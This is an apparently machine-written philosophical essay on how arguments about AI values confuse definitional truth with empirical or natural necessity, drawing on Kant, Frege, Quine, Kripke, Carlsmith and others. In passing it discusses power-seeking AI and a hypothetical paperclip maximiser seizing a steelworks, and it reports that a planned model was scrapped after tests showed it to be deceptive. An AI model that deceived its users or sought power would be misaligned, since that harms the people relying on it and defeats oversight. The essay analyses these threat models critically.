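# Mistaking claims about AI values for truths by definition

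## The mistake and the terms needed to describe it

Some writers hold that a sufficiently intelligent machine must turn out benevolent. Others hold that it must seek power, or that it must come to choose as if it were maximising a single measure of value. A "must" of this sort can rest on evidence, on a mathematical proof, on the laws of nature, or only on what the words "intelligence", "agent" and "power" mean. Philosophers call a statement *analytic* when it is true because of what its words mean, as "all bachelors are unmarried" is. No evidence about bachelors is needed to establish that statement, and none could overturn it. Some writers treat their conclusions about AI as equally certain, although those conclusions are not analytic.

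A blunt example from the optimistic side is *The Superwisdom Thesis* (Abecassis, 2025), a forum essay written with the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4. It argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) would pose no threat to human survival. It treats the capacity to tell better from worse as part of intelligence by definition ("It is definitional") and concludes that a superintelligence's good behaviour is a "logical necessity". This is a minor piece, and the forum's readers criticised it harshly, but better-known optimists argue similarly. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2019) dismisses the fear that an AI might follow one instruction to the letter and ruin everything else. Pinker writes that the ability to balance conflicting goals is not an add-on to intelligence; "it is intelligence". Yet the same essay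 describes goals as "extraneous to the intelligence". The two remarks are compatible, but a machine could balance the right goals only if it already had them.

On the pessimistic side, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains why an AI with faulty objectives would have reason to gather power. Carlsmith writes that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, and that "it is so almost by definition". The phrase applies only to the usefulness of power. Later in the same section, Carlsmith considers the further claim that capable systems with faulty objectives will by default seek power in unintended ways, and calls it "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim". Carlsmith therefore does not make the mistake, but a hurried reader could easily make it by applying "almost by definition" to the prediction that AI systems will seek power.

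The mistake is to present a conclusion as if it followed from the meanings of words, when it is empirical or is necessary for reasons unrelated to definitions.

### Kinds of truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) illustrates the basic contrast with two sentences, "Pediatricians are doctors" and "Pediatricians are rich". Anyone who knows that a pediatrician is a doctor who specialises in children can see that the first is true. The truth of the second also depends on what pediatricians earn, and philosophers call such a statement *synthetic*, which means not analytic. The sentences have the same grammatical form, but the difference shows when we deny them. "Not all pediatricians are doctors" sounds like a misuse of English, while "not all pediatricians are rich" sounds like ordinary information. W. V. O. Quine rejected the whole distinction,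 as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* recounts, but the everyday contrast is clear enough to work with.

*A priori* and *empirical* describe how a person can come to know something. Empirical knowledge requires evidence from observation. To find out whether it is raining, for example, a person has to look or ask somebody who has looked. Arithmetic is a priori, which means it can be known without such evidence. Nobody confirms that two times two is four by counting objects. A priori knowledge can still take work. The rules of arithmetic determine whether 29384209 is prime, an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Parable of Hemlock* (2008), but most people would have to calculate to find out.

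Something is *necessary* if it could not have been otherwise, and *contingent* if it could. Rain this morning would be contingent, because the morning could have stayed dry. There are different kinds of necessity, because things can be impossible for different reasons. A married bachelor is impossible because of what "bachelor" means. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because of the laws of physics, which we could not have learned by thinking about what "machine" means. This second kind is called *natural necessity*, and it covers whatever must happen given the laws of nature. People easily confuse the two kinds, partly because they say "must" for both in conversation.

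### Goals, superintelligence and alignment

Someone runs for a bus to get to work, works to earn money, and wants the money partly to spend evenings with friends. The evenings with friends are a *final goal*, something the person wants for its own sake. The bus, the job and the money are *instrumental goals*, which the person wants because they help with other goals. The same thing can be either kind of goal, since a miser wants money for its own sake. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only final goal is to deliver coffee therefore has an instrumental reason to stay in working order, whatever it feels, if anything, about its own existence. One commenter on Abecassis's essay used this distinction to object that a superintelligence might well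 recognise elegance, and find elegant solutions useful, without valuing elegance for its own sake.

*Superintelligence*, as most writers use the word, means an AI far more capable than humans across cognitive tasks. Calling somebody a brilliant burglar praises their skill without approving of burglary, and "superintelligent" can be read the same way, though not everybody reads it so. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the argument from superintelligence to danger has to assume that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, and a Kantian tradition in ethics holds that higher rationality would bring both a better understanding of morality and a better ability to act on it. Whether the word already includes wisdom or good aims is therefore part of the dispute. Neither side can settle it by stipulation, because a definition that includes wisdom is not evidence about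 the machines companies will build, and one that leaves wisdom out only fails to guarantee good aims, which does not show that real systems will lack them.

*Alignment* means getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend or, in Tarsney's rough phrasing, making sure that artificial agents want what we want them to want. Carlsmith distinguishes failures of alignment from ordinary incompetence. If an AI built to make money on the stock market misjudges a share price, it has failed while trying to do what its designer intended, like an employee who gives a bad presentation. A misaligned AI is more like an employee who steals from the company. The claim "an aligned AI is a good AI" is not true by definition, because, as Carlsmith notes, designers may have bad intentions.

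The word "misaligned" also covers a wide range of cases. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that if misalignment just means having goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, then a system that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would count as misaligned. It would be surprising if every AI avoided misalignment of that mild sort. But this doesn't support a conclusion of catastrophe, which requires a far stronger sense of the word and some reason to expect that people will build and release systems that are misaligned in that stronger sense.

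### Three versions of the mistake

A speaker who wrongly says "by definition" may or may not be wrong about anything else, so it helps to separate the cases.

**The conclusion is false or unproved.** An example is "Pediatricians are rich by definition." Pediatricians may or may not be rich, but being rich is not part of what "pediatrician" means. Similarly, nobody has so far proved that every superintelligence would be benevolent, and calling the claim true by definition does not prove it.

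**The conclusion is true but contingent.** Yudkowsky (2008) explains in *Arguing "By Definition"* that humans are vulnerable to hemlock because it contains coniine, an alkaloid that paralyses the muscles until the victim suffocates. If human biochemistry had evolved a little differently, hemlock might have been safe to eat. Similarly, suppose that most of the AI agents companies build over the next decades do turn out to seek power. That fact would be very important, but it could still depend on how the companies chose to train them. Someone who had insisted all along that agents seek power by definition would have been right about the outcome but would have missed the most useful fact about it, which is that different training might have prevented it.

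**The conclusion is necessary, but not by definition.** Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam pointed out that "water is H2O" may well be necessarily true, even though chemists had to discover it and the everyday meaning of "water" did not contain it. Philosophers call this metaphysical necessity. Other claims are necessary because they follow from the laws of physics or from a mathematical theorem. A claim about AI might turn out to be necessary in one of these ways. Someone who called it true by definition would then be right that it could not be false, but wrong about why. The reason matters because a theorem, for example, applies only to systems that meet its assumptions.

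The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in a podcast interview that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence forever, and his premises have different kinds of support. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) breaks the argument down. One premise is that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible. Another, which the paper classifies as definitional, is that permanent control would be analogous to a "perpetual safety machine". The impossibility of perpetual motion is a natural necessity that follows from thermodynamics, and an analogy cannot extend it to software. The argument therefore has to rest on Yampolskiy's other premises, such as the claim that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely, which can be checked by observation.

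### Why the label matters

In Yudkowsky's parable about the death of Socrates, an onlooker wonders whether the hemlock will really kill him. A student of philosophy replies that it is logically certain to, because men are mortal by definition and Socrates is a man. Socrates drinks the hemlock and is unharmed, so the student concludes, again as a logical certainty, that Socrates is not a man. The failed prediction doesn't refute the definition, because a definition of "man" doesn't by itself imply anything about whether Socrates will die. If mortality is part of what "man" means, nobody can be sure that Socrates is a man until he dies.

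Definitions of superintelligence can lead to the same mistake. If wisdom is part of the definition, no test of skill, however severe, could show that a machine is a superintelligence, and people would have to wait and see how it behaved. Abecassis leaves room for this move by classing a machine with immense optimising power and arbitrary goals as "something else entirely". Reclassifying the machine would not make it safer for the people living alongside it. The argument lacks an *application premise*, which states that some actual system satisfies the definition. Such premises are nearly always empirical, and the definition cannot provide them.

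The philosopher of science Carl Hempel explained in *On the Nature of Mathematical Truth* that the certainty of statements like "All bachelors are unmarried" comes with a "complete lack of empirical content". People who mislabel a claim about AI values as true by definition treat it as having this certainty even though it has empirical content.

The label also discourages people from looking further. Yudkowsky suggests that speakers say "by definition" when somebody has raised a doubt. People say that atheism is a religion by definition, but they don't bother to say it of Hinduism because nobody disputes it. If an onlooker has seen Socrates consulting herbalists about an antidote, that is relevant evidence, and anyone who replies that "humans are mortal by definition" is telling others to disregard it. Yudkowsky's evidence is an informal impression gathered over thirteen years, without statistics,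 and it includes some correct uses of the phrase, but the pattern is easy to recognise. A word such as "true" or "genuine" can have the same effect less noticeably. Aberdein (2006), in *Raising the Tone*, quotes Aldous Huxley on the brewers' trade papers and their praise of "true temperance", which turns out to include claret at every meal and three double whiskies after dinner. When Abecassis writes that "genuine intelligence" has never been separate from wisdom, it is fair to ask whether ordinary intelligence has.

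Speakers often leave a definition unstated, so there is no label to notice. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract the premises behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, against about 9% of their claims about present facts. On existential risk (roughly, the risk that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity), optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what causes what and what will happen. The data come from one podcast, and the models had to infer the unstated premises, so the percentages are approximate. Still, if the general picture is right, evidence could shift the main disagreements, and winning an argument by definition would not resolve them.

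Finding a mistake in an argument does not refute its conclusion, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also denies that intelligence is independent of values, but on biological grounds. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This argument may fail, since the link might not hold for machines that acquired their abilities in some other way. But unlike a claim that is true by definition, it can be tested against evidence. Carlsmith's report would lose very little without the phrase "almost by definition", because its case for expecting power-seeking rests on claims about how planning systems behave and what training does to them.

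## How analytic, a priori and necessary truths differ

"Pediatricians are doctors" is clearly analytic, but it is hard to say in general what makes a sentence analytic. A general answer would help with AI, because the disputed sentences, such as "a superintelligence would be wise", are less clear.

### Kant, Frege and Carnap

The modern distinction goes back to Immanuel Kant, who called a judgment analytic when the concept of its subject already contains its predicate. One of his examples was "All bodies are extended", because the concept of a body already includes being extended, or taking up space. "All bodies are heavy" is synthetic, because weight is an idea we add to that of a body. Kant also wrote that we can draw an analytic truth out of a concept using only the principle of contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jerrold Katz pointed out that these two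 descriptions do not cover the same sentences. "Bachelors are unmarried or the moon is blue" follows logically from "Bachelors are unmarried", but the concept of a bachelor contains nothing about the moon.

Kant thought that people could know some truths without observation even though those truths are not analytic. He called this knowledge synthetic a priori, and he included arithmetic in it. In his view the concepts of seven, five and addition do not contain the concept of twelve, so the mind has to combine them to see that 7 + 5 = 12. Kant put the foundations of ethics in the same category. A Kantian can therefore think that reason leads to morality without thinking that it does so by definition.

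Gottlob Frege and others objected that "containment" sounds like a fact about people's thoughts. Many people cannot think of Columbus without thinking "the discoverer of America", but that is not part of what the name means. Similarly, people who have watched many films about murderous robots may think of menace whenever they think of superintelligence, but this doesn't make menace part of the word's meaning.

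Frege instead counts a sentence as analytic if it is a logical truth or if replacing words with their synonyms turns it into one. A logical truth is a sentence that stays true whatever we put in place of its non-logical words. "All doctors that specialise in children are doctors" is a logical truth. If we swap in cats, chasing and mice, for example, we get "All cats that chase mice are cats", which is also true. "All pediatricians are doctors" is not a logical truth, because the same kind of swap can produce "All mice are cats". But it is analytic, because replacing "pediatricians" with its definition, "doctors that specialise in children", turns it into the first sentence.

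To show that "every superintelligence is wise" is analytic, someone would need a definition of "superintelligence" that turns it into a sentence like "every AI that is wise and far more capable than humans is wise". People would accept that sentence but dispute whether the definition gives the word's meaning.

Frege's method has trouble with "whatever is red is coloured". This looks as analytic as anything about bachelors, but nobody can complete the definition "red means coloured and ..." except by adding "red". Rudolf Carnap's approach avoids the problem by letting people lay down rules for a language, which he called *meaning postulates*. One such rule can state that whatever is red is coloured. The analytic truths of a language are then those its rules guarantee. Someone could also introduce a new word, such as "schmuncle" for an unmarried uncle, and "a schmuncle is an uncle" would be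 analytic from then on.

For Carnap, a sentence is analytic only relative to a language, and people choose their languages partly for convenience. If one writer adopts a rule that whatever is intelligent is wise and another doesn't, "intelligent machines are wise" may be analytic in the first writer's language and synthetic in the second's, even if the writers agree about every machine.

### Kripke's separation of the three properties

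Before 1970, few philosophers distinguished between a priori and necessary truths, and many hoped to explain both by saying that they were analytic. In his lectures that year, *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that "a priori" is about what people can know, while "necessary" is about how the world could have been. He stipulated that a statement is analytic if its meaning makes it true in all possible worlds (all the ways things could have been). An analytic truth is therefore both necessary and a priori, but a truth can have either property without being analytic.

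A claim can be necessary even if nobody is in a position to know it. Kripke's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody had proved or disproved it when Kripke lectured, but if it is true, it could not have been false, because the arithmetic for each even number is the same in every possible world. People can also learn an a priori truth from evidence. Somebody who reads on a computer screen that a number is prime believes it because they trust the computer, although they could have worked it out themselves.

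Kripke's reasons for calling "water is H2O" necessary are easiest to follow with gold. Kant had given "gold is a yellow metal" as an example of an analytic truth. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke asks us to imagine that gold is really blue and has only looked yellow because of an optical illusion common where gold is mined. If the illusion were discovered, newspapers would report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that gold does not exist. Conversely, iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold but isn't. People therefore use "gold" as a name for a kind of substance, and they can be wrong about the features they recognise it by. Chemists later found that this substance is the element with atomic number 79. Anything with a different atomic number would be a different substance, however yellow it was. Likewise, a liquid that looked and tasted like water but was not H2O would not be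 water. If Kripke is right, Kant was mistaken about what the concept of gold contains, which is a reason to be cautious when someone says what the concept of intelligence contains.

Kripke uses the standard metre bar as an example of the reverse combination, a truth that is a priori but not necessary. Suppose people define one metre as the length of a certain bar in Paris at a certain moment. They then know, without measuring the bar, that it is one metre long at that moment. But the bar could have had a different length then, for example if somebody had heated it. Kripke explains this by distinguishing definitions that give a synonym, as "unmarried man" does for "bachelor", from definitions that *fix a reference*, which means picking out what a word stands for. The definition of the metre uses the bar to pick out a length, and "one metre" stands for that length even when people talk about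 how long the bar might have been.

This example is less secure than the one about water. Kripke doubted whether people could learn a new fact about the world just by setting up a system of measurement. In *Naming and Non-necessity*, Salmon (2020) examines whether the sentence is a priori and notes that Kripke admitted in lectures in 1986 that the metre bar is not a "pure case" of fixing a reference by description.

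A University of Washington handout uses a four-cell grid to show how a priori and empirical truths can combine with necessary and contingent ones. In the traditional picture, every a priori truth is necessary and every empirical truth is contingent, so two of the cells are empty. Kripke's picture has examples in all four cells.

| | Necessary | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| **A priori** | All bachelors are unmarried (analytic); 7 + 5 = 12 (synthetic, according to Kant) | The standard metre bar is one metre long at the moment used to define the metre (arguably) |
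| **Empirical** | Water is H2O; gold has atomic number 79 | Some pediatricians are rich |

All the analytic truths are in the top left cell, but that cell may also contain truths that aren't analytic. The bottom left cell contains truths that are necessary but not a priori, so showing that a claim about AI is necessary doesn't show that people could know it without looking at any AI systems.

### Quine's objections

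Everything so far assumes that we can tell analytic truths from other truths. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that nobody had explained the difference. He accepted logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married". But "No bachelor is married" becomes a logical truth only when we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", and so we need to know what makes two expressions synonyms.

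Definitions do not explain what makes two expressions synonymous, because people who write dictionaries only report that the expressions are already used with the same meaning. It does not help to define synonyms as expressions we can exchange without making a true sentence false, either. Suppose every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. We could then exchange "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" in most sentences, although they differ in meaning. The exchange fails only in sentences like "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart", which becomes false if we replace the last word with "kidney". This gives the right result only if "necessarily" means something like "it is analytic that", but "analytic" is the word we were trying to explain, which is why Quine compared the argument to "a closed curve in space".

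Quine found the same gap in Carnap's rules. We can learn from them which sentences of an invented language are called analytic, but not what those sentences have in common that makes them analytic. As far as Quine could see, the rules differed from other true statements only by "appearing on a page under the heading 'Semantical Rules'".

Quine's second argument is against describing analytic truths as the ones that no experience could overturn. He held that we test our beliefs together, so when an experience conflicts with them, we can choose which to give up. A determined person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others, or by claiming to have hallucinated. Any belief can also be revised. Some people had proposed dropping even the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or not true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine concluded that the laws of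 logic differ only in degree from the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street.

Hilary Putnam gave more down-to-earth examples. A physicist in 1900 could have said that kinetic energy is, by definition, half an object's mass times the square of its speed. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, that formula is only approximately right, and the true figure for an object moving at half the speed of light is about 24% higher. Physicists gave up the old definition but went on talking about kinetic energy. Putnam also imagined the discovery that cats are cleverly disguised robots controlled from Mars. "Cats are animals" sounds true by definition, but people might well say then that cats had turned out not to be animals. Other philosophers, including Katz, dispute what these cases show. At the least, they show that a sentence can sound true by definition for a long time and then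 be rejected because of a discovery.

### Replies to Quine

The best-known reply to Quine is Grice and Strawson's *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956). They point out that people who use the words "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree about which sentences are which, even when the sentences are new to them. That would be very strange if the words marked no difference. They also think Quine set too high a standard for explaining "analytic" by wanting a strict definition that avoids every related term. Nobody can define "morally wrong" without using a related term such as "blameworthy", but few people conclude that "morally wrong" is meaningless.

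Grice and Strawson use an example to distinguish a claim that is impossible in practice from one that conflicts with the meanings of its words. Somebody tells you that a neighbour's three-year-old child understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. You don't believe it, but you would if the child could explain the theory and answer questions about it. Then somebody tells you that the neighbour's three-year-old child is an adult. You ask whether they mean that the child is very mature or has stopped growing, and they say no, the child is simply an adult. You stop disbelieving them and begin to suspect that they don't know what the words mean.

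Grice and Strawson accept that people could revise any sentence, but they distinguish deciding that a sentence was false all along from starting to use its words in a different sense. If "bachelor" came to include married men, "No bachelor is married" would become false, but nobody would have discovered anything about bachelors. They allow that in some scientific cases it may be pointless to ask which kind of change has taken place, and kinetic energy seems to be one of these cases.

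This reply seems right about ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that being analytic and being hard to give up are not linked in the way Quine's account suggests. Hardly anything could persuade us that there have never been black dogs, but we can easily imagine it. "A fortnight is two weeks" is a trivial matter of wording that people could easily change. But part of Quine's challenge remains. When somebody firmly holds a disputed claim and says that it is true by definition, we still need a way to tell whether they are reporting what a word means or what they are convinced of, and they may not be able to tell either.

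Boghossian (1996), in *Analyticity Reconsidered*, argues that "true by virtue of meaning" has stood for two different ideas. A sentence is *metaphysically* analytic if its meaning alone makes it true. Boghossian agrees with Quine that this idea is hopeless. People settled what "Either snow is white or it isn't" expresses by giving its words their meanings, but what it expresses was already true before anybody spoke. A sentence is *epistemically* analytic if understanding it is enough to justify believing it. Boghossian thinks we can defend this second idea, although it needs more than Frege provided. For Frege's account to explain how somebody can know that bachelors are unmarried, they must also be able to know, without observation, which words are synonyms and which sentences are logical truths.

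Philosophers still debate analyticity. García-Carpintero (2012), in *Vindicating Analyticity*, thinks Boghossian was too influenced by Quine when he gave up the metaphysical idea, and Lavers (2025), in *Mathematics is (mostly) Analytic*, defends a definition of analyticity intended to meet Quine's standards. The epistemic idea is the relevant one for arguments about AI, because somebody who says that a superintelligence is good by definition is claiming that we can accept this once we understand the words, without evidence about machines.

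Timothy Williamson denies that understanding a sentence ever guarantees that a person will accept it. *Reply to Boghossian on the A Priori and the Analytic* defends the example of someone who is competent with the word "and" but refuses to treat the step from "A and B" to "A" as logically valid. An eccentric theory of logic may have led this person astray, but they could still follow a recipe that calls for flour and eggs as well as anyone, and it would be odd to tell them they do not know what "and" means.

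This does not refute Boghossian's definition, which requires only that understanding justify a belief, since a person can have a good reason to believe something and still refuse to believe it. But it rules out one attractive explanation of how understanding justifies belief, namely that understanding a word consists in accepting certain sentences containing it. It also weakens a common charge in debates about AI, that someone who rejects a claim must misunderstand the words in it. If competent speakers can disagree even about "and", then a person who denies that intelligence includes wisdom need not be confused about the word "intelligence".

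### What a stipulated definition can still do

Quine made an exception for new expressions that people introduce purely as abbreviations. These are synonymous with the longer phrase because their inventor created them for that purpose, and Quine wished all synonyms were as easy to understand. Grice and Strawson thought this exception undermined his argument. They compared him to a man who understands what it is for one thing to fit into another only when somebody made it to fit. Both sides accept that a stipulated abbreviation is synonymous with the phrase it shortens, and this is enough for most practical purposes.

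If an essay stipulates that "guardian" will mean "an AI that is far more capable than humans and protects them", readers can replace the word with that phrase to see what follows. It follows that every guardian protects humans, but not that every guardian respects human freedom, because an AI might protect people by locking them indoors. Anyone, including Quine, could check this without a theory of meaning.

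The stipulation doesn't show that there will ever be a guardian. George Boolos raised a similar problem about arithmetic. Some philosophers hoped to derive arithmetic from the principle that two concepts have the same number exactly when the things falling under them can be paired off one to one. Boolos asked what guarantees that every concept has a number. If a principle about numbers needs such a guarantee, a definition of a kind of machine nobody has built certainly does.

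The unusual choice of "guardian" as a word for an AI also matters. If the essay had defined "superintelligence" the same way, readers would probably forget the stipulation after a page or two and apply the conclusion to whatever powerful systems companies build. The argument would then depend on the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", and all of Quine's difficulties would apply again.

A stipulation can also lose its special status when it becomes part of a scientific theory. Even if Isaac Newton had introduced "force" only as a name for mass times acceleration, physicists would still have kept or dropped the equation according to how well his mechanics as a whole explained the motions of planets and projectiles. Similarly, AI researchers can define "agent" however they like to prove a theorem, but whether the definition helps predict real systems depends on how those systems behave.

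### The word "intelligence"

"Intelligence" has no agreed definition, and nobody introduced it as an abbreviation for a longer phrase. People who define it are usually doing what Carnap called *explication*, which keeps the clear uses of a word and makes the unclear ones more precise. Quine noted that two explications can match on all the clear uses and differ elsewhere. One writer might define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and another as skill at achieving goals together with good judgment about which goals to have. Both definitions make Einstein more intelligent than a mouse, but they differ on a machine that plans brilliantly in pursuit of something terrible, which is the case people worry about. Ordinary usage developed without such machines to describe, so it may not favour either definition.

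Appeals to what everybody means by a word are unlikely to settle whether a claim is true by definition. In 2001, when an Ontario court considered whether the law could restrict marriage to heterosexual couples, the parties submitted sworn statements from philosophers about the meaning of "marriage". One wrote that the meaning was tied to heterosexuality and another that it wasn't, though both were competent English speakers with professional training in analysing concepts.

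Alternatively, "intelligence" may be less like "bachelor" and more like "polio". Doctors could once identify polio only by symptoms such as paralysis. After researchers found the virus responsible, doctors could change their tests for polio without changing what they meant by the word. People likewise recognise intelligence by its signs, such as learning quickly and solving unfamiliar problems, and researchers are still finding out what produces those signs. People also change their minds about what counts as a sign. When computers began to beat the best chess players, some people concluded that computers were intelligent and others that chess required less intelligence than they had thought. It may be pointless to ask whether those people revised a belief or a concept.

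If intelligence has an underlying nature, research could in principle show that it is inseparable from certain values, much as chemists showed that water is H2O. The argument that reasoning evolved to serve the needs of organisms is an attempt to find evidence of this kind. Its conclusion might be a necessary truth, but it would belong with "water is H2O" in the table and would likewise depend on evidence. Intelligence may instead have no underlying nature to discover, because no single thing lies behind all its signs.

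Humans may play a role here similar to that of the bar in Paris. Most people learn the word "intelligence" from human examples, so they might use it for whatever humans have so much more of than mice. Humans often combine cleverness with ambition and some concern for others. But the people we learned the word from could have had their intelligence without their kindness or ambition, just as the bar could have been longer than a metre. Kindness and ambition don't become part of the word's meaning just because they occur alongside intelligence in our examples.

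Finally, even if one side won the argument about the word "intelligence", the dispute about machines could continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar case. Some philosophers, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, have suggested that it is analytic that only living things can think. If linguists confirmed this, people who wondered whether a computer could do what a thinking brain does would hardly feel that they had their answer. They could introduce a new word, "think\*", which means "think" without the requirement of being alive, and ask whether computers think\*. Similarly, if "intelligence" in English turned out to include wisdom, people who fear powerful machines could say that they are afraid of intelligence\*, which leaves the wisdom out. If it turned out to include a drive to pursue goals at any cost, optimists could reply that companies should build machines with intelligence\*,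 defined without that drive.

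## Kinds of necessity, and which part of a claim is necessary

People say "must" and "cannot" for reasons other than the meanings of words and the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives several examples. You cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane, and you cannot castle in chess while your king is in check. In another example, Caesar tells Cleopatra that he could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked. She replies that he couldn't have, since he had promised to meet her there. Both are right, because they mean different things by "could". An argument that an AI "must" be good or "cannot" be controlled goes wrong if the reason for saying "must" or "cannot" changes partway through.

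### Six kinds of necessity

| Kind | Example | What makes it hold | What would show that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Every aligned AI is an AI | The logical form of the sentence | A false sentence of the same form |
| Mathematical | There is no largest prime number | The nature of numbers and other mathematical objects | A counterexample |
| Conceptual | A superintelligence is more capable than humans | The meanings of the words | A case that breaks the rule and that speakers can describe without misusing the words |
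| Metaphysical | Gold has atomic number 79 | What the thing in question is | Evidence that the same thing could exist without the feature |
| Natural | No signal between two data centres travels faster than light | The laws of nature | An observed exception, or evidence that the pattern would fail in other conditions |
| Normative | A company must not release a system it knows to be deadly | Moral principles | A good moral argument for an exception |

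Many philosophers treat most of these kinds of necessity as nested. A metaphysically necessary claim is true in every possible world, while a naturally necessary claim need only be true in every world that shares our laws of nature. On this view, logical, mathematical and conceptual necessities are special cases of metaphysical necessity. Some philosophers think the laws of nature could not have been different, in which case natural and metaphysical necessity coincide.

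Kit Fine argued in "The Varieties of Necessity" (2002) that these kinds of necessity cannot all be reduced to one. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, he traces necessity to "the identity of things, the natural order, and the normative order". Leech's *The Varieties of (Relative) Modality* (2015) defends the opposing view that natural necessity is only relative, meaning that a truth is naturally necessary if it follows logically from basic truths about nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fine worries that such definitions explain why the consequences of the laws of nature are necessary, but not why the laws themselves are. The dispute matters little for claims about AI, since on either view people have to discover the laws by observation.

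It is harder to tell a law from a pattern that merely happens to hold. One test is whether the pattern would still have held if circumstances had been different. Perhaps no emerald has ever decorated a royal crown, but one would have if some past king had had different taste. "Nothing moves faster than light" would still have been true if there had been more objects, or if they had moved in other directions. Likewise, if every advanced AI system so far had some worrying habit, we would want to know whether systems trained on other data, or for other tasks, would have had it too.

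Normative necessity differs from the other kinds because a moral requirement can hold even when people ignore it. It is morally necessary that nobody commits murder, but people commit murders every day. "A superintelligence must respect human life" may therefore be true as a moral requirement but false as a prediction. Even a proof that every rational being ought to care about others would not show that a superintelligence would care about them.

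### Weaker claims that sound like necessity

"Must" often marks a conclusion from evidence rather than any of these kinds of necessity, as in "The model must have seen the answer during training". Other writers openly claim something weaker than necessity, but readers remember the claim as stronger.

"By default" describes what happens unless somebody prevents it. Milk goes sour by default, but refrigeration delays this. Someone can agree that AI systems would develop bad goals by default and still expect ordinary precautions to work. To dispute the claim, they would have to show that the bad outcome needs some special cause.

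Whether a claim about "almost all" cases is true depends on what we count and how. Almost all whole numbers have more than a hundred digits, since only finitely many don't, but the numbers on restaurant bills usually have only a few. If almost all possible goals would be bad for humans, we can infer little from that about the goals of real systems unless training resembles picking a goal at random.

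"Very likely" expresses a probability given some evidence, and more evidence can change it. It also differs from "could easily have happened", which, according to the encyclopedia, depends on how small a change would have been enough to make the thing happen. A football team that lost could easily have won if one player standing an inch further to the left would have changed the result, even if everybody had rightly expected the team to lose.

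"Impossible" also has weaker uses. In October 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported Stuart Russell's reaction. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell regards perfect alignment as unattainable and thinks that turning what people want into a precise mathematical goal is extremely hard. This is an expert's judgment about a very difficult task, so it is more like the example of the flight from London to New York than that of the largest prime number.

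### Where the "must" belongs

Even when a claim does contain a real necessity, it may be unclear which part of the claim is necessary. Philosophers call this a question of *scope*. They write □ for "necessarily" and → for "if ... then", and the box can go in two places:

- □(P → Q): necessarily, if P then Q.
- P → □Q: if P, then necessarily Q.

Let P be "Tom is a bachelor" and Q be "Tom is unmarried". Then □(P → Q) is true, because there is no possible world in which Tom is a married bachelor. But if Tom is in fact a bachelor, P → □Q is false, because he could have got married last year.

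A *perfect paperclip maximiser* is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which always takes the best available means to that goal. Let P be "the system in the laboratory is a perfect paperclip maximiser" and Q be "the system in the laboratory takes the best available means to making paperclips". Then □(P → Q) is true by definition. If the best means is to seize a steelworks, a perfect maximiser seizes the steelworks. But P → □Q does not follow, because the engineers could have given the system a different goal, and it might then have left the steelworks alone.

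Q does not follow from either formula without P, which is a fact about the laboratory. If the system there helps people with their tax returns, the definition of a paperclip maximiser implies nothing about what it will do. Concluding □Q requires □P, which means that this system could not have been anything other than a paperclip maximiser. The claim that any system we build must behave like this requires P to hold of every system we could build, and it plainly does not.

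English makes the mistake easy. We say "if it's a paperclip maximiser, it must take the best means", where the "must" appears in the second half of the sentence but applies to the whole conditional. A few pages later, we drop the "if" clause but keep the "must".

The same thing happens with natural necessity. Suppose the laws of nature and every detail of a particular training run together guarantee that the resulting model will deceive its users. Then it is naturally necessary that *if* a company carries out that run, the model will deceive people, but no law of nature makes the company carry it out. The encyclopedia points out that we can define something like necessity relative to any set of truths, even the truths in a certain book, though nobody would call that a kind of necessity. An outcome that is inevitable "given current incentives and training methods" is avoidable if people can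 change the incentives or the methods.

### From a theorem to a machine

A mathematical theorem has the form □(P → Q), which means that, necessarily, if its assumptions P are true, its conclusion Q is true. In Euclid's geometry, for example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. A traveller who goes from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the Pole traces a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. This does not refute Euclid, because his theorem is about flat surfaces. A builder who uses the theorem to lay out a patio relies on an application premise, that the patio is flat enough, and checks it by looking at the ground.

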